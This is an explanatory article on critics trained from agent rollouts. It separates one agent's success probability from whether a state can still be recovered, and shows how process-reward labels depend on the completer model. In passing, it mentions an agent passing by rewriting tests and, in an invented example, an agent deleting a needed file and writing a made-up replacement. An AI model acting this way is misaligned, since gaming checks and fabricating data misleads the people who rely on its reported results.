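# What a critic trained on rollouts predicts: one agent's success or whether a state can still be saved

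## What does a critic trained on rollouts estimate?

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. It works through a task in turns, issuing a command and reading the result each time, until it submits its work or runs out of turns. Often nobody can tell whether the task succeeded until the tests run at the end. A critic is a second model trained to predict the outcome earlier, by taking in the run so far and outputting a number between 0 and 1.

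A critic's estimate can flag a run that is worth abandoning, or rank candidate next steps so that the agent takes the most promising one. It also helps in reinforcement learning, where training makes a model's actions more or less likely depending on how they turned out. There, the estimate can help identify which of a hundred steps deserves the credit or the blame.

A low number from a critic could mean that the current agent will probably fail from this state, or that no agent could succeed from it. Switching to a better agent might help in the first case but would not help in the second. Critics are usually trained to estimate the current agent's chance of success.

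### States, policies and rollouts

A state is everything that the rest of the run depends on. For a coding agent, that includes both the current files on disk and the transcript of commands and replies in its context. Two agents with identical files can behave differently because one has read a misleading error message. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, explains that when the latest observation reveals only part of the situation, a good rule for acting has to draw on the whole history. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, accordingly give their critic for language agents the full record of the interaction.

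A policy is the rule that picks the agent's next action, and the model's weights are only one part of it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent on real software repairs and froze every setting before the first run. Their policy consisted of the model (Qwen3.6-27B with its "thinking" mode off), the software around it with its default prompts, a sampling temperature of 0.70 (which sets how random the model's choices are), and a limit of 100 steps. Rewriting the prompt, removing a tool or cutting the limit to 50 steps would produce a different policy, even with the same weights.

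A rollout is one run of a policy from a given state to the end of the task, scored as success or failure. Because the policy samples its actions at random, two rollouts from the same state can end differently. The value of state s under policy π, written V^π(s), is the probability that π succeeds when it continues from s.

### From rollouts to training labels

The direct way to measure V^π(s) is Monte Carlo estimation, which means running π from s many times and taking the fraction of successes. Shen and colleagues do this by replaying a recorded run. They start a fresh container, re-execute the recorded commands in order, and check after each one that the output and the changed files match the record. Then they give the agent its old messages, the steps it had left and a new random seed, and let it continue. They run eight continuations from each of a series of checkpoints for a first estimate,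 and up to 32 at the interesting points.

This takes a lot of compute, with an average of 331 continuations per failed run. Replay reconstructed only 70 of the 94 runs on which it was tried, because some commands print something different every time.

Nobody can afford that for every state in a large training set, so critics usually learn from a shortcut:

1. Run the policy on many tasks and keep a record of each run.
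2. Score each finished run 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Copy that one score onto every prefix of the run, that is, onto every intermediate point from the first step to the last.
4. Fit a network that reads a prefix and outputs a number, with a penalty for the distance between the number and the copied score.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) trained a critic this way on maths problems in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. They sampled many solutions per question, marked each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a language model with one small extra layer to predict the mark, using squared error. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, their model solved 11% of problems when it wrote down its most likely answer, and 78.7% when the critic chose which partial solutions to extend. Liu and colleagues do much the same for agents that shop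 on a simulated website or carry out household tasks in a text game, but use cross-entropy (a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes) instead of squared error.

Because step 3 copies the score to every step, if an agent works sensibly for 39 steps and ruins the run at step 40, all 39 sensible steps get the label 0. The method still works because other runs pass through similar early steps and succeed, and the critic has to give those steps one score that fits all of these runs.

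### Why the loss leads to V^π

Suppose ten runs pass through the same state and three of them succeed. The critic must give that state a single score f. Its squared error is (f − 1)² for each success and f² for each failure, which totals 3(f − 1)² + 7f². The total is 3 at f = 0, 2.5 at f = 0.5, and 2.1 at f = 0.3. It is smallest at 0.3, the fraction of runs that succeeded, because its slope, 20f − 6, is zero there.

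With unlimited runs the same thing happens to the probability itself. Call the true success probability p. The average squared error is then

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

For squared error, the average penalty is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is noise that no critic can remove, and the first is zero only when f = p. For cross-entropy, the average penalty is −p log f − (1 − p) log(1 − f), whose slope, −p/f + (1 − p)/(1 − f), is also zero at f = p. Since the runs that reached s went on by following π, p is V^π(s), so both losses are minimised when f = V^π(s).

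Yu and colleagues give this proof for squared error and state the result as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the question and the steps so far. Their formula has no symbol for the model that wrote the solutions, although that model produced every label and a different model would have produced different ones. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) include the policy in the formula and point out that all the states in one run can have the same label but different values.

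*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, distinguishes two kinds of critic. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of marked solutions. A value function usually learns from fresh rollouts of the agent in training, so its labels change as the agent does. The fixed labels also came from some policy's attempts, so both kinds of critic estimate the success rate of the policy that finished the runs, called the completer.

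A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and its target depends on how the steps are labeled. Lambert notes that human annotators judge whether a step is correct, which is not the same as whether the solution is on its way to the right answer. When the labels come from rollouts that start at each step, the target is a success probability.

In practice, trained critics estimate V^π with mixed success at best. The algebra assumes many runs through each state, but a long transcript typically occurs only once, so the network has to generalise from similar transcripts. Wang and colleagues tested critics trained alongside maths-solving models with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In one solution the model made a false claim ("The only solution is x=0"), and repeated rollouts showed that its chance of success fell by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.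 Even with the policy held fixed, a standard critic got the direction of such changes right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues found that critics for agents ranked alternative decisions less accurately the further those decisions were from the end of the task. A real critic's score is therefore a noisy estimate of V^π, and often a poor one for comparing neighbouring steps. A more accurate critic would still estimate V^π, not a different quantity.

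### The best that any policy could do

Q^π(s, a) is the probability of success if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The advantage of a is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the change in the policy's success probability from taking a. The advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from π, because V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over those actions.

The optimal value, V*(s), is the highest success probability that any policy could achieve from s under the same budget and permissions. These limits must be the same because a policy with twice the turns or with administrator rights would be solving a different task.

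V^π(s) can never exceed V*(s), because π is one of the policies over which V* takes the maximum. V^π averages over the possible next steps, weighted by how often π takes them, while V* assumes the best choice at every step. Murphy calls computing V^π policy evaluation and computing V* policy optimisation. The training recipe above is policy evaluation, since it averages over rollouts of π and never takes a maximum. The two values are equal only if π already does as well as possible from s, and the definitions allow a gap of up to 1.

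Research on automated planning, which deals with finding action sequences that reach a goal, has had a word for the worst case for a long time. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state from which even the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0. In the notation here, V*(s) = 0. A state is recoverable if V*(s) is above 0, so that some policy can still succeed. (*Alive* is the nearest planning term, which *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) uses for states that the agent can reach and that are neither goals nor dead ends.)

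*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) draws the distinction that matters for critics. A state is "a dead-end for π" if the policy π never reaches the goal from it, and simply a dead end if no policy does. Every dead end is a dead end for π, but the reverse does not hold. The wording in papers on agents often blurs the two. For instance, Shen and colleagues locate a "point of no return" in a failed run, after which their agent almost never succeeds, though they state that they measure value relative to the agent and its budget.

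V* is a maximum over all possible policies, including ones nobody has built. If some sequence of permitted commands would finish the task, a policy that issues exactly those commands counts, however unlikely any current model is to find them.

### One deleted file, two states

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that analyses a file of measurements. Partway through, while clearing up what looks like clutter, it deletes the file, and the task cannot succeed without it.

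In state A, a single command can restore the file from version control, which stores earlier copies of a project's files. This agent rarely runs that command. It tends to write a made-up replacement and continue, and its success rate from A is 0.02. A stronger agent usually restores the file and has a success rate of 0.7. The best possible policy restores it immediately and has a value near 1.

In state B, nobody added the file to version control, and the agent has deleted the only copy. No policy can reconstruct the measurements, and the tests compare against results that depend on them, so every policy has value 0. The numbers are invented, but the situation is fairly ordinary.

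| | State A (a stored copy exists) | State B (the only copy is gone) |
|---|---|---|
| This agent, V^π | 0.02 | 0 |
| A stronger agent | 0.7 | 0 |
| Best possible, V* | near 1 | 0 |

A flawless critic trained on this agent's rollouts gives A a score of 0.02 and B a score of 0, so the scores are almost the same even though the situations are very different. The training loss also barely penalizes a critic that fails to tell them apart. Predicting 0 for both adds only 0.0004 to the expected squared error on A, and a handful of rollouts from either state would usually all fail.

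Credit for individual steps also barely distinguishes the two cases. Suppose that just before the deletion the agent's chance of success was 0.6 and the best possible chance, V*, was near 1. Deleting the file has an advantage of 0.02 − 0.6 = −0.58 for this agent if a stored copy exists, and −0.6 if none does. But V* stays near 1 after the deletion if there is a copy, and drops to 0 if there isn't.

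The value of 0.02 in state A also depends on the agent's habits. Suppose that restoring the file brings the agent's value back to 0.6, and that it never succeeds otherwise. Then it must restore the file in about one run in thirty, since 0.6/30 = 0.02. Now suppose that a line added to its prompt, telling it to check version control whenever a file is missing, makes it restore the file in nine runs out of ten. Its value in state A rises to 0.54, with the same weights and the same files on disk. No line in the prompt would raise its value in state B.

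The critic's estimate also depends on what the transcript shows. If the transcript shows the deletion but no sign of whether a stored copy exists, A and B look identical to the critic, and its best estimate for both is the average of their values. If the two are equally common, a critic trained on the stronger agent's rollouts would estimate 0.35 for each, which is wrong for both.

Replacing the agent, or merely editing its prompt, creates two problems for a critic trained on the old one. First, the correct prediction for a given state changes. For state A it was 0.02, and under the stronger agent it is 0.7. Second, the new agent gets into states that the old one seldom or never reached. For example, it might save its work to a separate branch before tidying up, which the critic has not seen in any transcript. The critic's scores in such states may be wrong because its training data didn't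 cover them. Broader training data can fix the second problem, but not the first if the data still come from the old agent, because more of its rollouts from state A only estimate 0.02 more precisely. Whether a low score marks a dead end depends on the first problem, which would exist even if both agents visited exactly the same states.

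## Can one agent's failures show that a state is a dead end?

In practice, one agent's failures cannot show that a state is a dead end, even if there are many of them. A single success does prove that the state is recoverable.

If policy π succeeds even once from state s, then s is not a dead end, because V^π(s) is above 0 and V*(s) is at least as large as V^π(s). A failure doesn't prove that s is a dead end, because another policy might have succeeded, or the same policy on another try. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, where they judged robot-control policies from recorded attempts. They call an action catastrophic if it is sure to lead to a dead end, and feasible otherwise. Every action in a successful attempt must have been feasible. A failed attempt could be due to bad luck or poor choices, so they had no confirmed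 examples of catastrophic actions and used methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples.

A successful run of 60 steps proves that every state along the way was recoverable, even one just after an apparent blunder, but a failed run doesn't show whether any state before the end was recoverable. The usual way to train a critic still labels the failed run's states 0 and the successful run's states 1, and gives both labels equal weight.

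Even a success shows only that the agent could get a passing score from that state. If it passed by rewriting the tests, the run doesn't show whether the program could be repaired.

### What a string of failures rules out

Suppose n rollouts from a state all fail. If the agent's true success rate there is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

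p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Rollouts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

An agent that succeeds 31% of the time would fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty. Higher success rates are therefore hard to believe after eight straight failures, but any lower rate remains plausible. If all n rollouts fail and n is above about 30, the highest plausible rate is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many rollouts, and it never reaches 0.

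*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the warning that zero observed events do not show zero risk. *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a quantum-computing paper, applies the formula to 30 trials without a success and gets an upper limit of 9.5% on the success rate. It also warns against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros.

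To certify a "point of no return" in a failed coding run, Shen and colleagues require the upper limit on the agent's success rate to fall below 0.15, which they check with 24 continuations. An agent that could still succeed one time in ten would fail all 24 about 8% of the time. After certification, this agent may therefore still have a modest chance of recovering, and the certificate doesn't limit the success rate of other agents.

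In state A of the file example, where a stored copy exists and the agent succeeds 2% of the time, eight rollouts all fail with probability 0.98^8 = 0.85. In state B, where the only copy is gone, they always fail. So A and B usually get the same label. If the two states were equally likely beforehand, eight failures would raise the probability of B from 0.50 to 1/(1 + 0.85) = 0.54. Reaching 0.95 would take about 150 failures in a row, and that number depends on knowing that the success rate in A is 2%. If the rate were 0.1%, 150 failures would raise the probability of B only to 0.54.

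Real agents produce the same pattern, which is easiest to see in a task's starting state. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran command-line agents 32 times on each task. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times, while the larger GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. On another, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 runs. A random sample of eight of those runs would miss that success three times out of four.

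Shen and colleagues ran two agents eight times each on the same 150 software repair tasks. The weaker agent never solved 65 of them, and the stronger never solved 28. So the stronger agent solved at least 37 (65 − 28) of the tasks that looked hopeless from the weaker agent's runs.

Misleading failures do not always come from the weaker model. *Bank-World* (2026) tested several models eight times each on 25 banking tasks. In one of its two settings, Sol never fully passed 11 tasks and Grok never fully passed 3, so Grok fully passed at least 8 of the tasks that Sol never did. Yet Sol was more consistent. It passed five tasks on all eight attempts, while Grok passed no task every time. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge work, at least one of eight leading models passed each of 113 tasks, and on 44 of those tasks only one model passed.

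### Recoverable in how many attempts?

An agent with a low success rate can try again, if it can return to the same state and tell when it has succeeded. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe the best-of-K policy, which samples K answers, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. With a perfect scorer, it fails only if all K attempts fail. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, that happens with probability (1 − p)^K, so best-of-K succeeds with probability

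1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Success rate per attempt | K = 8 | K = 64 | K = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| 0.02 (state A) | 0.15 | 0.73 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0 (state B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict definition, the number of attempts K doesn't affect whether a state is recoverable, because 1 − (1 − p)^K is 0 only when p is 0. But nobody can act on a success probability of one in a million, so in practice "recoverable" needs a threshold. If the threshold is a one-half chance of at least one success, a state with p = 0.05 is lost with eight attempts and recoverable with 64. The budget that defines V* should therefore include the number of attempts, along with turns and permissions.

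Eight failures are not enough to determine which row of the table applies. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) makes this point about maths problems on which a majority vote over eight samples had failed. With 110 more attempts and a perfect checker, the chance of success would be 10.4% at p = 0.001 and 99.6% at p = 0.05, and the failed vote does not show which value of p is closer to the true one.

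A model that fails to solve a problem once may still solve it given many attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%. Labeling an issue as lost after one failed attempt would have been wrong for a large share of the issues the model could solve.

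The formula assumes a perfect check of success, which agents often lack. On 100 command-line tasks, Suvarna and colleagues found that 42% of Qwen3.5-9B's single attempts passed, and that 85% of the tasks had at least one passing attempt among 32. When Qwen3.5-9B chose which attempt to submit, it passed 54% of the tasks. When GLM-5.2 chose from the same attempts, 65% passed. For an agent that has to pick its own answer, the success rate from 32 attempts is much closer to 54% than to 85%.

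Even under the strict definition, whether a state is a dead end can depend on the turn limit. If the repair takes ten turns and six remain, the state is a dead end under that limit but recoverable under a longer one. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, 31% of the main agent's continuations used up their remaining steps, and all of these counted as failures. When they restored the weaker agent's full step budget at each checkpoint, the largest drop in its success rate came later in all ten runs they examined.

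### Would unlimited rollouts settle it?

A good objection is that if an agent with full support failed forever from a state, this would show that the state is a dead end. Full support means the policy gives every possible action some probability, however small. If V*(s) is above 0, some finite sequence of actions can end in success. A policy with full support has a positive chance of taking that whole sequence, so V^π(s) is above 0 too. Since V^π(s) can never exceed V*(s), the two are zero in exactly the same states.

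Language models seem to give every action some chance of being tried. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) explains that the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero unless the software blocks some of them. On this view, enough rollouts of one agent would show whether every agent would fail from the same state.

Collecting enough rollouts can be impractical. Suppose the only way out of a state takes five commands in a row, and the agent has a 1% chance of choosing each one. Its success rate is then 0.01^5, or one in ten billion, and bringing the 95% limit down to that level would take about 30 billion failures. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, reports about 250 runs per hour for a small coding agent on a single graphics card. At that speed, testing one state with 30 billion runs would take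 nearly 14,000 years.

The same thing happens in games without language models. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a position in Pommerman where a player must escape a bomb that explodes after nine moves. Only one of the 5^9 (about two million) possible paths is safe. A player moving at random would survive about once in two million tries, but a competent player survives easily.

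Maths problems give a cleaner test because a blank page is never a dead end, since a policy that writes the right answer would succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attempts by Pythia models on 128 such problems. The success rates clustered near zero. The paper points out that a rate below one over the number of samples is too small to measure, so a problem the model rarely solves can look the same as one it never solves. It also shows that, when success rates cluster this way, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks roughly like k^(−b) for some constant b. If b were 0.5, quadrupling the attempts would only halve the unsolved share. Failure after any number of attempts therefore doesn't show that the remaining problems are impossible.

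Training can also make a problem solvable when it looked hopeless. *The Invisible Leash* describes many correct answers as "effectively invisible under finite sampling" until training raises their probability. Failure over a very large number of attempts is about the strongest evidence rollouts can give that a problem is hopeless, but Setlur and colleagues report that reinforcement learning found solutions to hard problems that their earlier model could not solve in that many attempts.

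Many agents also lack full support. The coding agents that Shen and colleagues studied used top-p sampling at 0.80, which keeps the most likely options for each token until their probabilities add up to 0.80 and discards the rest. Suppose that in state A, the version-control command begins with a token that has a probability of 0.03, and more likely tokens already fill the 0.80. The agent will never begin the command at that point, however many times it runs. It might still get there by another route, for example by first writing a remark about backups that makes the command more likely. If top-p sampling blocks every route, V^π is exactly 0 while V* is near 1, and judging from even infinitely many rollouts, we would wrongly conclude that the state is a dead end.

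Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest token, so if the environment is also deterministic, all rollouts from a state are identical and a thousand failures provide no more information than one. Ordinary sampling also wastes attempts, though less severely. K independent draws all miss an option of probability q with probability (1 − q)^K, and *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) argues that standard samplers use many of their draws to repeat the same likely continuation.

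The software around the model can also remove actions. An agent with only a file editor and a button that runs the tests cannot issue version-control commands. Whether its success rate of 0 is evidence of a dead end depends on where the restriction comes from. If the task's rules forbid version control, no permitted policy can use it, so V* is also 0 unless the state can be recovered another way. If the rules allow it and the agent merely lacks the tool, the state is recoverable and the agent fails because of its own limitation. Failures caused by a turn limit that the agent's software sets below the task's limit likewise don't show that the state is a dead end.

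### What a critic could learn from the text

A critic can pool evidence from similar states, so it does not need hundreds of rollouts from each one. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 runs in which the agent deleted a file it needed. In 5,000 of them the transcript shows that a stored copy exists, and about 100 of these succeed. In the other 5,000 the transcript shows that there is no copy, and none succeed. A network trained on the transcripts could learn this difference, which eight rollouts from a single state would usually miss. The upper limit on the success rate of the second group would be about 0.0006, but this applies to the group's average, so a few of its states could still be recoverable.

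Giving both groups the same score barely increases the training loss, as with states A and B earlier, so training does little to teach the network the difference. Even a critic that learned it would score the first group only 0.02. A critic that correctly judged state A to be recoverable and scored it near 1 would have an extra squared error of about 0.96, so training would lower that score even though the state is recoverable. If the agent's sampling settings ruled out the restoring command entirely, all 10,000 runs would fail, and the labels would not reflect the difference at all.

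A language model used as a critic may well have learned from its earlier training that version control can restore files. Training on outcomes rewards that knowledge only where it helps predict this agent's results, and signs that the agent is confused often predict them better. Shen and colleagues found that in 35 of 47 failures of their main agent, the largest drop in success came at or before the agent's first edit. The agent had usually adopted a wrong explanation of the bug while it was still reading code. Little or nothing in the repository had changed, and the agent had solved each of these tasks in at least two of its eight original runs. A critic trained on such runs would learn to recognise the wrong explanation, which helps predict whether the agent will succeed but is little evidence of whether the task can still be done.

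*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) shows that a critic tied to the policy that performs the task can classify safe states as dead ends where the agent has explored too little. To avoid this problem, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, train on the lowest probability of a bad outcome that any future treatment could achieve.

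One agent's success rates can still be evidence about better agents. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) found that in about two-thirds of the reinforcement learning environments it examined, the actions that look best when a random policy finishes the episode are also optimal. This helps only when the poor policy succeeds often enough for its values to differ between actions. Setlur and colleagues note that a weak model's success rate is close to 0 from most states, so its values barely distinguish one step from another.

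People can sometimes tell whether repeated failures mean a dead end by reading the task. For OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, engineers audited 138 software problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The engineers could distinguish hard problems from broken ones by reading the problems and their tests, which was not possible from the 64 runs alone. A critic could learn to do the same from labels like theirs, but the outcomes of o3's runs do not include those labels.

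## How much do the labels change when a different model finishes the run?

The labels change quite a lot, judging from experiments on mathematics, where people can read a solution and mark the first wrong step. In one experiment, two completers of similar size gave different labels to about a fifth of the steps. In another, the labels from seven completers agreed with human markers on only 61% to 67% of steps, and the largest completer did not have the highest agreement.

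### Soft and hard labels

Most of this work builds on *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023), which trains a process reward model without paying people to mark every step. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A model called the completer writes N continuations from the step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. With three successes out of eight, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

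The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of V^π(s), with the completer as π. A critic trained on hard labels instead learns the success rate of best-of-N, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N if each continuation succeeds with probability p. As N grows, the hard label eventually indicates only whether this completer can ever succeed from the step.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained their main critic on hard labels, mostly for convenience, since a language model can then output one of two tokens. Soft labels gave a critic of about the same quality.

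The labels were checked against 160 hand-marked steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With LLaMA2-70B as completer and N = 4 continuations per step, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Their accuracy fell at larger N, because more continuations give a wrong step more chances to end in a right answer. The soft labels got closer to the hand labels as N grew.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues also compared completers and found that larger ones gave labels closer to the human labels. Between the 13-billion-parameter model and the 70-billion one, though, accuracy rose only from 85% to 86%, a difference of one or two labels on 160 steps.

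The labels also depended on the completer's training data. Removing the questions behind the 160 steps from LLaMA2-70B's training data made its labels markedly worse, and the paper concluded that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance. The labels therefore reflect the completer's familiarity with the question as well as the step itself.

### Weak completers fail after good steps, and strong ones repair bad steps

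In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) mapped where the labels go wrong. They used four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two Qwen models specialised in maths. They tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Each completer wrote eight continuations from every step, and they took the first step from which all eight failed as that completer's prediction of the first error.

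The guess comes too early when the completer under-estimates a correct step because it is too weak to finish the problem even from a sound beginning. If the guess comes too late, the completer has over-estimated a wrong step because it corrected the mistake and still reached the right answer.

The formula for hard labels shows why it is difficult to avoid both. The table gives the chance that the hard label is 1 in two invented cases.

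| | Success rate per continuation | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step, weak completer | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Wrong step, strong completer | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.94 | above 0.99 |

Running more continuations makes a correct step less likely to be mislabeled but a wrong step more likely to be. Under-estimation also builds up over a solution. Suppose a solution has five correct steps before its first mistake, and the weak completer succeeds 10% of the time from each. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds from a given step is 0.57, so the chance that all eight fail from at least one of the five steps is 1 − 0.57^5, or 0.94. Labels from this completer will therefore nearly always place the first error too early.

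Ding and colleagues also used 16 attempts to estimate each completer's self-confidence (SC), which is its success rate when it starts from the bare question. Under-estimation occurred mostly on low-SC questions, as one would expect. The stronger Qwen model over-estimated mostly on high-SC questions, while the Llama models over-estimated at all levels. On high-SC questions, when a completer detected an error but misplaced it, it usually placed the error slightly too late.

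Overall, they counted 56.2% of the data labeled by Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% of that labeled by Qwen2.5-Math-7B as noisy. They concluded that a completer's strength should match the difficulty of the problem, because otherwise the labels can fail to distinguish good steps from bad ones. A very strong completer solves a very easy problem from any starting point, so all of its labels are 1, while a very weak one fails an Olympiad problem from any starting point, so all of its labels are 0.

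### Larger completers do not give steadily better labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven completers on the test part of PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. All seven are Qwen2.5 models, and four are maths specialists. The table shows how well their hard labels matched the human ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if the labels miss many steps of the target kind or wrongly include many others.

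| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | F1 without repaired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Maths 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| Maths 7B | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Maths 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| General 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.610 | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| General 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| General 32B, instruction-tuned | 0.631 | 0.549 | 0.680 |

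Training in maths affected F1 much more than model size did. The best F1 came from a model of the smallest size, 1.5 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.15 lower. Size made little difference within each group. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters lowered F1 for the plain maths models and raised it slightly for the instruction-tuned ones, and the three general models differed by at most 0.03.

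This seems to contradict *Math-Shepherd*, where larger completers were better and 86% of the labels were right, but the difference is probably due to the test conditions. *Math-Shepherd* tested on 160 steps of grade-school maths, with completers that had been trained on the same questions. The problems behind PRM800K are harder, and newer models are better at correcting themselves, so a right final answer is weaker evidence that every step before it was right.

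The last column of the table supports this explanation. Xie and colleagues had a second language model, also with 7 billion parameters, read each successful continuation. If a later step explicitly corrected the step in question, they counted the continuation as a failure for that step. With this change, the general models gained the most, and the gap between the best and the worst completer shrank from 0.18 to 0.05. So a good part of the disagreement between completers probably came from differences in how often they repaired mistakes.

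The filter can't fix the opposite error, because when a continuation fails after a correct step, the failure doesn't show that the step was correct. To handle these cases, Xie and colleagues trained a critic on the filtered labels, replaced any label that differed strongly from the critic's prediction, and repeated the process.

Two of their examples show how the original labels affect a critic's scores. One solution included a step stating that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37). A critic trained on plain hard labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and a critic trained on the filtered labels gave it 42.6. In the other solution, a step correctly converted a base-3 number to 23. The first critic gave it 40.3, and the second gave it 90.6.

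### Longer solutions and the cost of labeling them

Reasoning models often notice and correct their own mistakes in long solutions. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) tested three published critics on solutions that all ended in the right answer. Some had no wrong steps, while others had mistakes that the model later corrected. The *Math-Shepherd* critic accepted 79% of the error-free solutions but only 27% of the repaired ones. The best of the three accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones.

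To measure directly how much the labels depend on the completer, they also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same examples of long reasoning, then had both label the steps of 1,000 solutions. The two models gave the same hard label to 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer.

Some of the 21% disagreement is sampling noise that would remain even if both completers were the same model, so the effect of swapping the completer is smaller than it looks. For example, if the true success rate from a step is 0.10, two separate batches of eight continuations give different hard labels 49% of the time (2 × 0.57 × 0.43).

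Sampling more would reduce the noise, but it takes a lot of computing. Labeling close to a million steps with eight continuations each took Yang and colleagues about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics cards, or around 83 seconds per step. They preferred to have a language model read and judge each step. When people checked both the verdicts and the reasons, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and the reasoning model o1 96%. The figure for o1 may be too high, because o1 also helped to produce the reference labels.

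Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, search for the first wrong step instead of checking every step in order. They start near the point where an error is likely, given the difficulty of the problem, and then repeatedly halve the range. They also sample less on easy problems. On 800 faulty solutions, this reduced the generated text by 64%, from 76.67 million tokens to 27.30 million. But the search only works if the success rate drops at the first error and stays low. If a solution goes wrong and then recovers, the success rate can rise again, and the search may miss the error.

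### Correcting for the completer's strength

If a weak completer's labels are too low because it often fails anyway, one could divide by how often it succeeds anyway. Ding and colleagues do this with the corrected label

min(c / SC, 1),

where c is the completer's success rate after the step and SC is its success rate on the whole question. They imagine a perfect annotator who would give each step its true score, and use SC to estimate how far the completer falls short of it.

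As an invented example, suppose a weak completer has an SC of 0.2 on some question and a strong one has 0.8.

| Step | Weak: c | Weak: corrected | Strong: c | Strong: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, routine step | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Mistake that both seldom repair | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Mistake that only the strong one repairs | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Step that supplies the key idea | 0.60 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

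In the top two rows the correction works, and the completers agree even though their raw success rates differ by a factor of four. In the third row they still disagree, because the strong completer's advantage after this mistake is much larger than its advantage on the question as a whole. The correction assumes that a completer falls short by the same proportion at every point in a solution, and that assumption fails when the completer has to repair a mistake. In the last row the cap at 1 hides that the step tripled the weak completer's chance of success.

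The correction is least reliable when SC is close to 0. Suppose SC is 1/16, or 0.0625, and a sound step leaves the success rate unchanged. The corrected label then depends on chance. It is 0 if all eight continuations fail, which happens 60% of the time. Otherwise c is at least 0.125, the ratio is at least 2, and the label is 1. If the true SC is 0.01, all 16 attempts at the question fail 85% of the time, which makes the estimate of SC 0 and the ratio undefined.

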